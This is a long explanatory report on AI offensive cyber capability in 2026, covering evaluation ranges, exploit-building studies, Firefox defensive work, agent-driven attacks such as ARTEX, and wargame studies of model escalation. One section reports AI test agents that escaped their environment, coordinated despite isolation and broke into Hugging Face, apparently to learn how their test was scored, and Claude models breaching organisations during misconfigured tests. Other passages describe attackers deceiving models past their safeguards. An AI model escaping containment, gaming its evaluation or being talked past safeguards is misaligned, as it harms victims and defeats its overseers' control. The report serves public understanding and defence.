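AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", is the published test most directly relevant to critical infrastructure. It simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers and software that run physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack.

Mythos Preview failed this test in April. It got stuck in the office-computer part of the range, so the failure provided almost no evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May, the newer version became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. This result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, and it comes from one model on one simulated plant without defenders.

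The range shows that at least one model can now carry out the industrial part of an attack, and that an improved version of the same model can change a result within weeks. But even a reliable completion rate would not measure damage. A real plant may have mechanical safety devices and operators who can run the equipment by hand, and how long a town went without water would depend on those as much as on the break-in. The range also does not measure whether anyone wants to attack such a plant.

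### The joint test of Kimi K3

British and American officials at UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. They call their assessment preliminary because their access to the model allowed only a few tests. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. However, Kimi K3 placed ahead of Opus 4.6 on "The Last Ones" because it completed one run, while Opus 4.6 had never completed any.

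Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reaches a similar conclusion from separate tests. Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches much better than GLM-5.2, which had solved nothing in the same set of challenges. Kimi K3 made some progress on Irregular's hardest set but had no verified success.

The two governments switched off the filters that surround the public versions of the American models, so the comparison measured what the models can do, not what an ordinary user can get from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking the simulated network. For someone without special access, the practical difference between Kimi K3 and the best closed models may therefore be smaller than the scores suggest.

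The Decoder suspects that Kimi K3 was distilled from Claude, meaning that it was trained on Claude's answers. That would explain its weakness at hacking, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few good examples. If that is right, a developer could close the gap by other means. Z.ai says it kept the base model of GLM-5.2 for GLM-5.3 and improved it by adding more tasks, practice environments and computing power in the later stages of training.

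### Fixes that arrive too late

When the developers of an open-source program fix a flaw, they usually change the public code before the update reaches users. Anyone who studies the change can learn what was wrong with the old version, which most people are still running. Turning that knowledge into an exploit used to take rare expertise, which gave users some time to update.

The time between the release of a security fix and a working exploit for the flaw it repairs is shrinking. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes for the core of Microsoft Windows, whose source code is not public. Each Windows attack gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic's publicly available models could also build some exploits when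 the company turned off their safeguards.

Epoch's $1,000 Firefox exploits showed in October that an open-weight model could do similar work. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of the browser and the code changes published after that version. For each of six releases, the model produced an attack that could read files on a victim's computer when the victim opened a web page. Each attack took the model between 12 and 48 hours, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026).

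If an attacker needs two days to build an exploit from a public fix, and users receive that fix 14 days after it becomes public, the exploit works against all of them for 12 days. Cutting the delay to seven days reduces this to five. People who put off updates remain exposed for longer, as do operators of industrial equipment who have to wait for a planned shutdown. Epoch therefore advises developers to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, and to avoid publishing fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws they reveal.

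The six successes are not fully independent, because in every case GLM-5.3 also needed the same unpublished flaw. It rediscovered this flaw each time and used it to escape the browser's sandbox, a barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, closed the flaw in the release of 27 October after Epoch reported it. The model therefore needed more than the published fixes for each attack, and it might have done worse without the unpublished flaw. Finding that flaw is still evidence of considerable skill.

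Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* reports that the AI model GLM 5.3 learned to find and exploit vulnerabilities in Firefox. It cautions that the researchers worked in a specially prepared environment and that the result does not mean any user could repeat the attack. Epoch spent about $100,000 trying the same thing on Chrome and failed, though a better model might succeed.

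AI models have still become much better at exploiting software flaws since spring. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) described several hundred attempts to have Opus 4.6 exploit flaws it had found in Firefox. The attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two crude exploits, which worked only after the researchers had removed the sandbox and some other protections. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that AI then favoured defenders, because models found flaws much more easily than they exploited them, and predicted that this advantage would not last very long. Less than eight months later, a model that anyone could download was getting past the sandbox.

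### What the same models did for Firefox

The strongest evidence that AI models help defenders also comes from Firefox. Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as it had fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then received early access to Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had identified, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*.

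Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws across all its releases that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025 and 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026. In addition to the 271, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists 41 flaws reported by outsiders and 111 found by Mozilla's staff. The staff found about a third of those 111 with Mythos Preview, a third with other AI models and a third with older methods. Mozilla itself therefore used AI to find roughly 345 of the 423, or four in five.

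Mozilla needed more than access to a model to find and repair flaws. The earlier models it tried had reported so many imaginary flaws that checking them took more time than the models saved. Its new system required the AI to confirm each suspected flaw by running a test. Staff still had to remove duplicates, judge how serious each flaw was and get the repairs to users. More than 100 people contributed code. Some of the repaired flaws were 15 or 20 years old.

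Of the 271 flaws, Mozilla rated 180 as high-severity, meaning that normal browsing could trigger them. That figure is not a count of attacks prevented, because real attackers generally have to combine several flaws to get through Firefox's layers of protection, and Mozilla does not usually check whether each flaw can be exploited. The layers worked well in some cases. Mozilla's engineers saw in the logs that the models repeatedly tried to escape by a route that an earlier change to the browser's design had closed.

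Mozilla's repairs are in some ways better evidence than any range result, because they changed software used by hundreds of millions of people. Their effect on the balance between attack and defence is harder to judge. If the monthly number of repairs fell while Mozilla used its models to search as thoroughly as before, that would suggest Firefox was approaching the decisive defensive advantage that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. GLM-5.3's success in the autumn suggests that Firefox had not yet reached that point. More repairs also give attackers more published changes to study before the updates reach users.

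### Early access for defenders

Mozilla's collaboration with Anthropic is an example of a wider policy of letting defenders use a model first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak worked with companies, foundations, governments and other organisations to find and fix flaws before open-weight models reached the same level. jyn's blog essay *a year to fix security*, otherwise gloomy about GLM-5.3, credits the two programmes with a lot of good, though both later became commercial products. OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their most capable security models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

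Defenders can use models on their own systems as well as on the software they buy. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in its research platform. The models found real ones, including an error in the cloud environment that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The platform was a working system with existing defences, so the exercise was more realistic than a test on a cyber range, although AISI's staff had the owner's permission and help.

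AI models now help find vulnerabilities faster than developers can fix them. Z.ai says that its models and partner security teams found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and that human experts reviewed them. When it announced them in August, only 53 were public. Most of the others remained secret to give the projects time to respond. Mozilla could assign more than 100 people to its repairs, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. After a project publishes a fix, every hospital or waterworks that uses the software still has to install it.

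## Case reports of AI-assisted attacks across borders

Attackers were trying AI models on real networks at the same time as AISI and others were testing them in simulations. According to Microsoft, most malicious users in early 2026 had AI write scam messages, translations, summaries of stolen data, and malicious code that they then used themselves. By the autumn, several groups were giving a model a target and letting it choose and run the commands. The best-documented tool for this is ARTEX, which passed from security testers to criminals and spies within months.

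### How ARTEX spread

ARTEX began as a personal project of a product lead at the Chinese security company ThreatBook, according to Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide*. The same developer had written ScopeSentry, a widely used program that lists an organisation's internet-facing systems. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026) describes ARTEX as a layer of AI agents on top of that earlier work. The developer published ARTEX for testers whom companies hire to attack their networks and report the weaknesses, but the same steps can be a crime if the network's owner has not agreed to them.

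Misuse of ARTEX began within weeks. By mid-August, about three weeks after publication, the working files of an attacker who later broke into South Korean banks were publicly accessible online, but nobody reported on them publicly for about seven weeks. Google's investigators found several groups using ARTEX in break-ins from late August, and iTnews reports that some of them were extortion crews.

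The South Korean campaign ran from late September to early October. CrowdStrike thinks one person in China probably ran it for money. Shinhan Bank and Yegaram Savings Bank reported breaches of personal data affecting about 25,000 and 40,000 people respectively, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). The attacker got into one bank through a loan-enquiry service for brokers and another through a mobile system for employees. ARTEX ran mainly on a DeepSeek model. The attacker also used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6, and asked Anthropic's Claude for help finding Telegram groups that trade in Korean data. The attacker carelessly included a Telegram username and a home city in one prompt.

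CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October. The next day, the developer took the code down and issued a statement, quoted in *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026), denying any part in the attacks and ending maintenance and public releases. The withdrawal came too late to stop the two largest known campaigns. One was already under way, and the other began nine days later.

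A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state ran the campaign already under way. The group has been active since 2021, and Microsoft found that it had used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations since September. In October the group took over credentials belonging to ConnectWise Cloud Backup, a service that backs up companies' emails and files. Customers had given the service access to their accounts, so the group could use the credentials to try to enter all of them.

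Press reports differ widely on how far the group got. According to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026), Microsoft wrote that Storm-0940 had tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' cloud environments and that most of its targeting failed. Infosecurity Magazine, describing a later FBI notice, instead reported that the group had gained access to more than 2,250 customers. The security company Huntress, which had noticed the intrusion before Microsoft said who was behind it, confirmed unauthorised entry to 162 corporate accounts, according to Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026). Microsoft cautions that a successful sign-in doesn't prove that anyone read or copied the customer's data.

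In several cases, the group gained administrator-level control of an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. ConnectWise took several of its cloud services offline during the investigation and expected restoring Cloud Backup to take several days, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) reports. The company found no sign that the attackers had accessed the stored backups.

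On 17 October, the espionage group Vapor Panda began a campaign with ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. Its targets over the next 11 days included foreign ministries in Europe, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. It also targeted 19 organisations in the United States, in fields such as medicines, semiconductors, defence and nuclear energy. Many articles say that it compromised about 140 targets. The Vanguard USA (2026) traces this figure to CrowdStrike's estimate, given to the news site CyberScoop, that roughly 70 per cent of the targets were either confirmed victims or, with moderate confidence, showed signs of a successful intrusion. CrowdStrike's own report confirms further activity inside the networks of nine organisations, where the group installed a program that let it return, so nine is the minimum number compromised.

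By November, ARTEX was available in copies, translations and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. The internet-scanning company Censys found 1,465 machines with an ARTEX control panel open to the public. *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that about 650 of them belonged to two blocks of identical machines, leaving roughly 815 that look like separate installations. *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Check Point counted 2,557 systems that had hosted a panel at some time. Neither figure counts only attackers, because legitimate testers also use the program. Only 155 of the machines Censys found also ran another program that Censys classes as a threat, and that class includes ScopeSentry, which many security staff use openly.

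India's computer emergency team warned on 4 November that a group using ARTEX was attacking financial and cryptocurrency firms. Investigators in Japan reportedly found the tool on six foreign servers targeting about 80 businesses. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Amazon's decoy computers recorded a campaign in which attackers stole the digital keys companies use to buy AI services, then used the victims' accounts to search for more keys at the victims' expense.

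### How much the people did

In the cases that investigators describe most fully, a person chose the targets and set the goals. Vapor Panda's operator also gave the agents instructions in Chinese when they reached a decision point. Help Net Security reports that the group got into a Greek government body after the operator supplied a file of login keys from 2022, which the organisation had probably never replaced, and another key from a 2024 email leak. The agents made good use of this material, but it had been stolen long before ARTEX existed.

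CrowdStrike does not name the Greek body. Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* infers that it is the foreign ministry, because a Greek official had blamed a known Chinese group for an attack there and the details are similar. This inference may well be right.

The agents mainly added speed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike says that a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Many of those commands achieve nothing, since ARTEX works partly by trial and error. In the exposed installations Check Point examined, agents still failed often enough to matter and sometimes reported successes that had not happened. But failed attempts are cheap. In one Vapor Panda intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the prices AISI used in its tests, those tokens would cost about $17 with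 DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $1,190 with Claude Opus 4.6, although ARTEX's mix of tokens may differ from AISI's.

A smaller campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America shows more clearly how attackers divided the work between people and AI. The attackers, whom Kaspersky describes as Chinese-speaking, used a different open-source framework called CyberStrikeAI. They broke in by hand, spent about a day looking around and then did nothing for two weeks. They then installed the agent, so the model started inside the network, as on AISI's ranges. Gaining control of the network's administrator accounts took three to four days after that.

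The obvious comparison is with GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the Chinese state-sponsored group that it caught using Claude in 2025. According to Paul, Weiss, Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of that operation on its own. That percentage is hard to interpret, because choosing which ministry to attack takes a few minutes but determines everything that follows. Anthropic said the group got into a small number of its approximately 30 targets. It later wrote that the group had used no more techniques than attackers it rates as a medium risk, and that the operation stood out because an AI agent coordinated the stages. The group had to build the coordinating software itself, but anyone has been able to download a version of it since July 2026.

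In May 2026, Google reported that criminals were preparing to exploit a previously unknown software flaw on a large scale. It had high confidence that they had developed the exploit with AI assistance. The criminals were planning the campaign themselves and seem to have used the model to write code. By September, Google was describing a case closer to ARTEX. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that an attacker, probably motivated by money, used a coding chatbot and written instructions to assemble a set of agents that stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours.

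TeamT5, a Taiwanese research company, has obtained scripts and logs from hackers affiliated with the Chinese government. The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reports that one group used DeepSeek to write exploits and another used it to map a company's systems. A third attacked a Taiwanese company's email with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek. TeamT5 says that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks. Other changes over the same period, such as new orders from Beijing, could explain part of the increase.

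| Case | What people did | Models | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Deceived Claude about the purpose; did 10 to 20 per cent of the work | Claude | Entry to a small number of about 30 targets |
| Google, May 2026 | Planned a mass attack | Not named | An exploit ready for use |
| South Korean banks | One person, probably, ran several AI tools | DeepSeek, GLM-5.3, Grok 4.6, Claude | Data on about 65,000 people |
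| Storm-0940 | Not described in detail | Not named | 162 accounts entered, by Huntress's count |
| Vapor Panda | Chose targets, supplied stolen keys, gave instructions | DeepSeek and an unidentified commercial model | Nine confirmed victims, about 140 estimated |
| African and Latin American institutions | Broke in by hand | Not named | Control of administrator accounts |

These cases are better evidence that AI lets attackers reach more targets than that it lets beginners carry out attacks. Storm-0940 and Vapor Panda had both been active since 2021, so neither was a beginner. The FBI warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations, and the South Korean case is the most likely example. But CrowdStrike found that this attacker had combined AI with traditional hacking methods, and nobody outside the case knows how much the attacker could have done without AI.

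### Whether attackers needed open weights

RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a September commentary from the British defence institute, found that most documented misuse had until then involved closed models. It nevertheless urged police and lawmakers to prepare for criminals' use of open-weight models before it became routine. *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a November study for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, treats the spread of open-source AI among malicious non-state actors as a growing risk that policy has not kept up with. In the ARTEX cases, the non-state actors mostly wanted money.

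The FBI's November notice suggests the opposite of RUSI's finding. Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, especially DeepSeek's open-weight Flash models. Attackers' habits may have changed between the two reports, but the evidence also comes from different sources. Developers can report only the misuse they can see, so closed models will tend to be over-represented in case reports as long as developers write most of them.

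Attackers who used an open-weight model did not necessarily need its weights. DeepSeek is also available as an online service, and most of the reports do not establish how the attackers accessed it. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* raises the possibility that Vapor Panda saved money by running models itself. The FBI attributes DeepSeek's popularity to its ability, its low price and its lack of visible resistance when an attacker presents the job as a security test. An online service can have all three qualities.

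None of the published cases clearly required attackers to download a model's weights. GTG-1002 deceived Claude, and so did a group that TeamT5 calls Slime22, which posed as an engineer to get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to help it move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems. A Chinese start-up of about ten people, which sold hacking tools to at least four groups, asked ChatGPT about decrypting messages that the company had taken from an employee of a Western think tank. The thieves in Amazon's report used other people's accounts.

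Model weights would matter more after a ban, since no supplier can cut off an attacker who has a private copy. The Korean security company Genians found signs that Kimsuky, a hacking group linked to North Korea, had experimented with models on its own machines. But attackers don't necessarily choose the strongest model they can download. TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, which its researchers believe costs hackers too much to run.

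### Power, water and hospitals

No published case shows an AI-assisted attack that physically disrupted a power station, a waterworks or a hospital. In the closest case, the American National Security Agency, the FBI and other agencies warned on 19 August that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated programs against Siemens industrial controllers used in energy, water and farming. The agencies called this an active threat (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). They believed that the attackers were studying the equipment and preparing to disrupt it later (Infosecurity Magazine, *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*). If so, the attackers were taking steps like those AISI tests on its simulated plant, but no damage had been reported.

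Other attacks in 2026 did cause physical damage, but AI has no established role in them. On the night of 11 October, hackers raised the temperature in commercial refrigerators at about 700 sites across France, mostly supermarkets, and at least 15 fires broke out, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. One supermarket owner put the total cost at up to tens of millions of euros. Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) says the hackers also attacked several small hydroelectric plants, where the French cybersecurity agency reported "moderate effects".

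In November another wave of attacks reached refrigerators used by the French blood service, and staff had to move some of the blood. They noticed the problem quickly enough to prevent serious consequences, according to TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking* (2026). The same article mentions a British power plant that went offline for several days in August and attacks on more than 30 water utilities in Minnesota that month. It links these incidents to Iranian hackers but not to AI.

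France blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for the October attack, and Iran denies involvement. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that Iran had used "a Chinese model". He offered no evidence, and Chinese state media denied the claim, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026). French investigators found that the hackers had located refrigerators with a Chinese-made scanning tool, according to UA.News' *France links supermarket freezer attack to Iran*, which cites Ars Technica. The tool was not necessarily an AI model, since programs that list internet-connected machines existed long before language models.

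The French attack seems to have been easy. Several of the refrigerators were obsolete or ran outdated software. Kapoor and his co-authors recommend comparing AI with its substitutes, and when equipment is this exposed, AI may add little for an attacker who already knows what to look for. It could add more by helping people who don't know, or by letting one operator deal with thousands of slightly different installations at once. ARTEX has already had the second effect in office networks. The FBI lists energy and health care among the sectors that ARTEX's users have attacked, but the results investigators describe are stolen data and compromised computer accounts.

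### When a developer's own agents break in

In some of the 2026 intrusions, AI agents acted without direction from criminals or spies. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

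The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. In the meantime, Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion as it would any hostile attack, and it completed the investigation with an open-weight model after commercial models had refused.

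Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems.

These cases don't fit the usual account of proliferation, because nobody had downloaded or stolen the models. The models were running on their developers' premises, where control should have been strongest. The cases also make intent harder to judge. A government that found such an intruder in a ministry's network would see skilled, fast and persistent activity coming from a foreign company's computers, and could easily mistake it for espionage until the company worked out what had happened and said so.

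### How far to trust the reports

Most of what the public knows about ARTEX comes from CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Google, Check Point, Censys and Amazon. All of them sell security products or services, and several also sell AI. CrowdStrike (2026) ended the announcement of its annual threat report by offering a free trial. These commercial interests don't make the findings false. Huntress and Microsoft independently noticed the ConnectWise intrusion, and the South Korean banks reported their own losses. But a security company has a reason to give journalists the higher count of 140 victims rather than nine.

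The reports also come from fewer independent sources than their number suggests. The FBI's notice draws on South Korean and ConnectWise cases that the companies had already published, and dozens of articles repeat the notice. Outsiders can check little of this because the companies rarely name the victims. Meyers told Korean reporters that some of Vapor Panda's attacks on Korean foreign-policy organisations had succeeded, but he would not name the organisations or say how much they had lost.

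CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. Use of ARTEX almost certainly grew, but investigators also got better at recognising it. The program leaves its name in files and accounts, and after the first reports investigators knew what to look for. Security companies also see the most attacks where they have customers. In one case Vapor Panda's operator told the agents to find computers without CrowdStrike's software, and CrowdStrike necessarily sees less of what happens on such computers.

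Attribution in these cases is less certain than the use of group names implies. CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the attacker in the South Korean case was a Chinese speaker, partly because the prompts were in Chinese and partly because ARTEX came from China. The language of the prompts is reasonable evidence, though anyone with a translation program could fake it. The tool's origin is weak evidence about its user once people all over the world have copies. Kaspersky uses a similar argument about CyberStrikeAI but has better evidence, such as server restarts that mostly fell within Chinese business hours. Beijing regularly denies conducting or condoning such hacking, as CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* notes. In the French case, the evidence included traces of Farsi and servers linked to earlier attacks, but Reuters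 could not establish exactly how the investigators had reached their conclusion.

The known cases probably over-represent careless attackers. The person behind the South Korean thefts left working files on an open server, and similar carelessness let Check Point study the ten installations. Kaspersky observes that in the attacks it studied, the model stays on the attacker's side and the victim's computer receives the same kinds of commands that human hackers have sent for years. An agent's speed may reveal it, but if a group slowed its agents down, removed ARTEX's name from the files and ran a downloaded model on a well-secured machine, the victim might never learn that AI was involved.

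## Simulated crises and observed dependence between states

A government that cannot tell who broke into its networks may retaliate against the wrong country. The spread of AI could also unsettle relations between states by changing the advice leaders receive in a crisis, or by making one country dependent on another's models. Researchers have run experiments on crisis advice, and several countries already depend on foreign models. Work on the fear of rivals and unknown attackers is still mostly theoretical.

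### Language models in charge of imaginary countries

The experiment that started much of this research used models that are now obsolete. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a language model each govern an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. Every day each copy chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers did not tell the models that it was a simulation. They tested five models, ten times each, from three starting points: a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack.

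To compare the games, the researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity, numbered *x* from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for a nuclear attack, and scored each action 2<sup>*x*</sup> − 4. A peace offer scores −2, conventional violence 28 and a nuclear attack 60. GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral situation rose from 10.15 to 26.02 over the game, and no model's score fell significantly in any situation. For the four models trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, nuclear attacks made up at most 0.21 per cent of actions. For GPT-3.5, that still came to about 1.2 nuclear attacks per game, because the eight countries together took hundreds of actions. A version of GPT-4 without this training chose a nuclear attack about 7 per cent of the time.

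Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, recruited 214 national-security experts, divided them into 48 teams and asked them to advise the American president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models played the same game by simulating whole teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The newer models did so for fewer actions, GPT-4 for 10 and GPT-4o for 9.

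Human teams that had tried to calm the situation in the first of the game's two rounds acted aggressively in the second 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 to 86 per cent for the models. The simulated team members hardly ever disagreed with one another. Describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they chose. The models could roughly imitate an average team but could not show how a particular leader would behave.

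*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models and found more alarming results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led nuclear-armed countries against each other in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. A model reached all-out nuclear war three times, though in two of those cases it had chosen a less severe action and a random accident built into the game escalated it. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent.

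The rules explain part of this result. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made concessions would have lost territory. Deadlines seem to have mattered too. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, although Payne notes that the two sets of games also had different storylines.

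In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models without an opponent. They gave each model 151 scenarios with fixed lists of responses, varied the country it was advising and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in at most 2 per cent of its answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent. When asked whether a country should acquire nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99 per cent of the time.

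These figures conflict with Payne's less than they seem to, because each game contains many decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions per turn. If models chose to use nuclear weapons in 2 per cent of decisions, independently each time, about 47 per cent of games of that length would include nuclear use at least once. Payne's rules probably account for much of the remaining difference.

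Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, made the reward for a nuclear strike as large as possible. Each model advised a country in the last round of a game, when a strike guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. Five of the nine models launched in at least 68 per cent of runs under every condition. Some of the others launched at different rates depending on the language. When the country was going to win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. With the English text, an instruction to reason in English raised the rate to 93 per cent, while an instruction to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37 per cent.

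| Study | What escalation brings under the rules | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Nothing, because the scenario ends with the answer | Under 2 per cent of answers |
| Rivera and colleagues | Changes in military, economic and political indicators | 0 to 0.21 per cent of actions (about 7 per cent for the model without safety training) |
| Payne | Territory, and eventually victory | 95 per cent of games |
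| Touchent | Certain victory without retaliation | At least 68 per cent of runs for five of nine models |

The studies used different models and counted different things, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But nuclear use was common in the two games that rewarded escalation with victory and rare in the two studies that did not. This suggests that a model's behaviour in a simulated crisis depends heavily on what the designer tells it to achieve.

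### Advice to people who still decide

According to Jensen and colleagues, every nuclear-armed state except North Korea and Israel has promised in some form that people will control any use of its nuclear weapons. Games in which models command the weapons therefore cannot estimate how likely a real war is. AI advice would cause a war only if a model recommended something dangerous and a leader who would otherwise have refused followed the recommendation. The experiments measure how often models make such recommendations, but none gave human teams an AI adviser and checked whether it changed their decisions.

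Advice from AI models could affect governments' decisions. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials who face more information than they can check may start to carry out a model's proposals with little thought. A foreign ministry with few analysts may be more tempted to do this than a large one, and cheap models make it possible for almost any ministry. Models also answer in many languages. If Touchent's finding holds outside a board game, two governments could ask the same model the same question in different languages and receive different advice.

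The advice may also vary by chance. In Jensen's study, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asks a question once cannot tell whether the model would give the same answer again. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some do threaten early use.

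Fixed lists of answers can also make models look less cooperative than they are. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions about arms control, the models chose it in 14 of 24 cases. Each time, they proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met, an option the original list lacked.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that users can control these tendencies. They repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small open-weight model. Adding an instruction to think about de-escalation before acting reduced the average escalation score by 57 per cent. Lowering the model's temperature setting, which makes its output less random, reduced the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

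This is good evidence that instructions matter but weaker evidence that the resulting advice is safe. Elbaum and Panter tested only one model, and the score does not measure whether a country protected its interests, so a government that gave in to every demand would score very well. An operator who can make a model more cautious with fewer than 50 words can presumably also make it more aggressive. If the operator runs downloaded weights, no supplier will see the instructions.

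### Fear of a rival's progress

A government may also act because it fears another country's AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe how this could produce a stand-off in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task:

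1. A country that controlled a superintelligence could threaten the survival of its rivals. If it lost control of the AI, they would be in danger too.
2. Rivals would therefore not wait, and would disable any project that seemed about to gain such an advantage.
3. Every country can foresee this, so none can safely attempt to gain a monopoly.

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM states threaten to attack a research project before it has hurt anyone. MAIM therefore depends on rivals knowing how far the project has come. Rivals can find large data centres by satellite and estimate how much power they use. But a data centre that trains a new model may look the same from outside as one that serves customers, and a better training method may leave no visible sign. A government would act too late if it underestimated a rival's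 progress, and might attack an ordinary project if it overestimated it.

Rivals must also be able to do enough damage without starting a war. Hackers might corrupt a training run or damage equipment, but the developer could repeat the work if its staff and copies of its data survived. Bombing a data centre would do more lasting damage, but few governments would see it as a limited measure.

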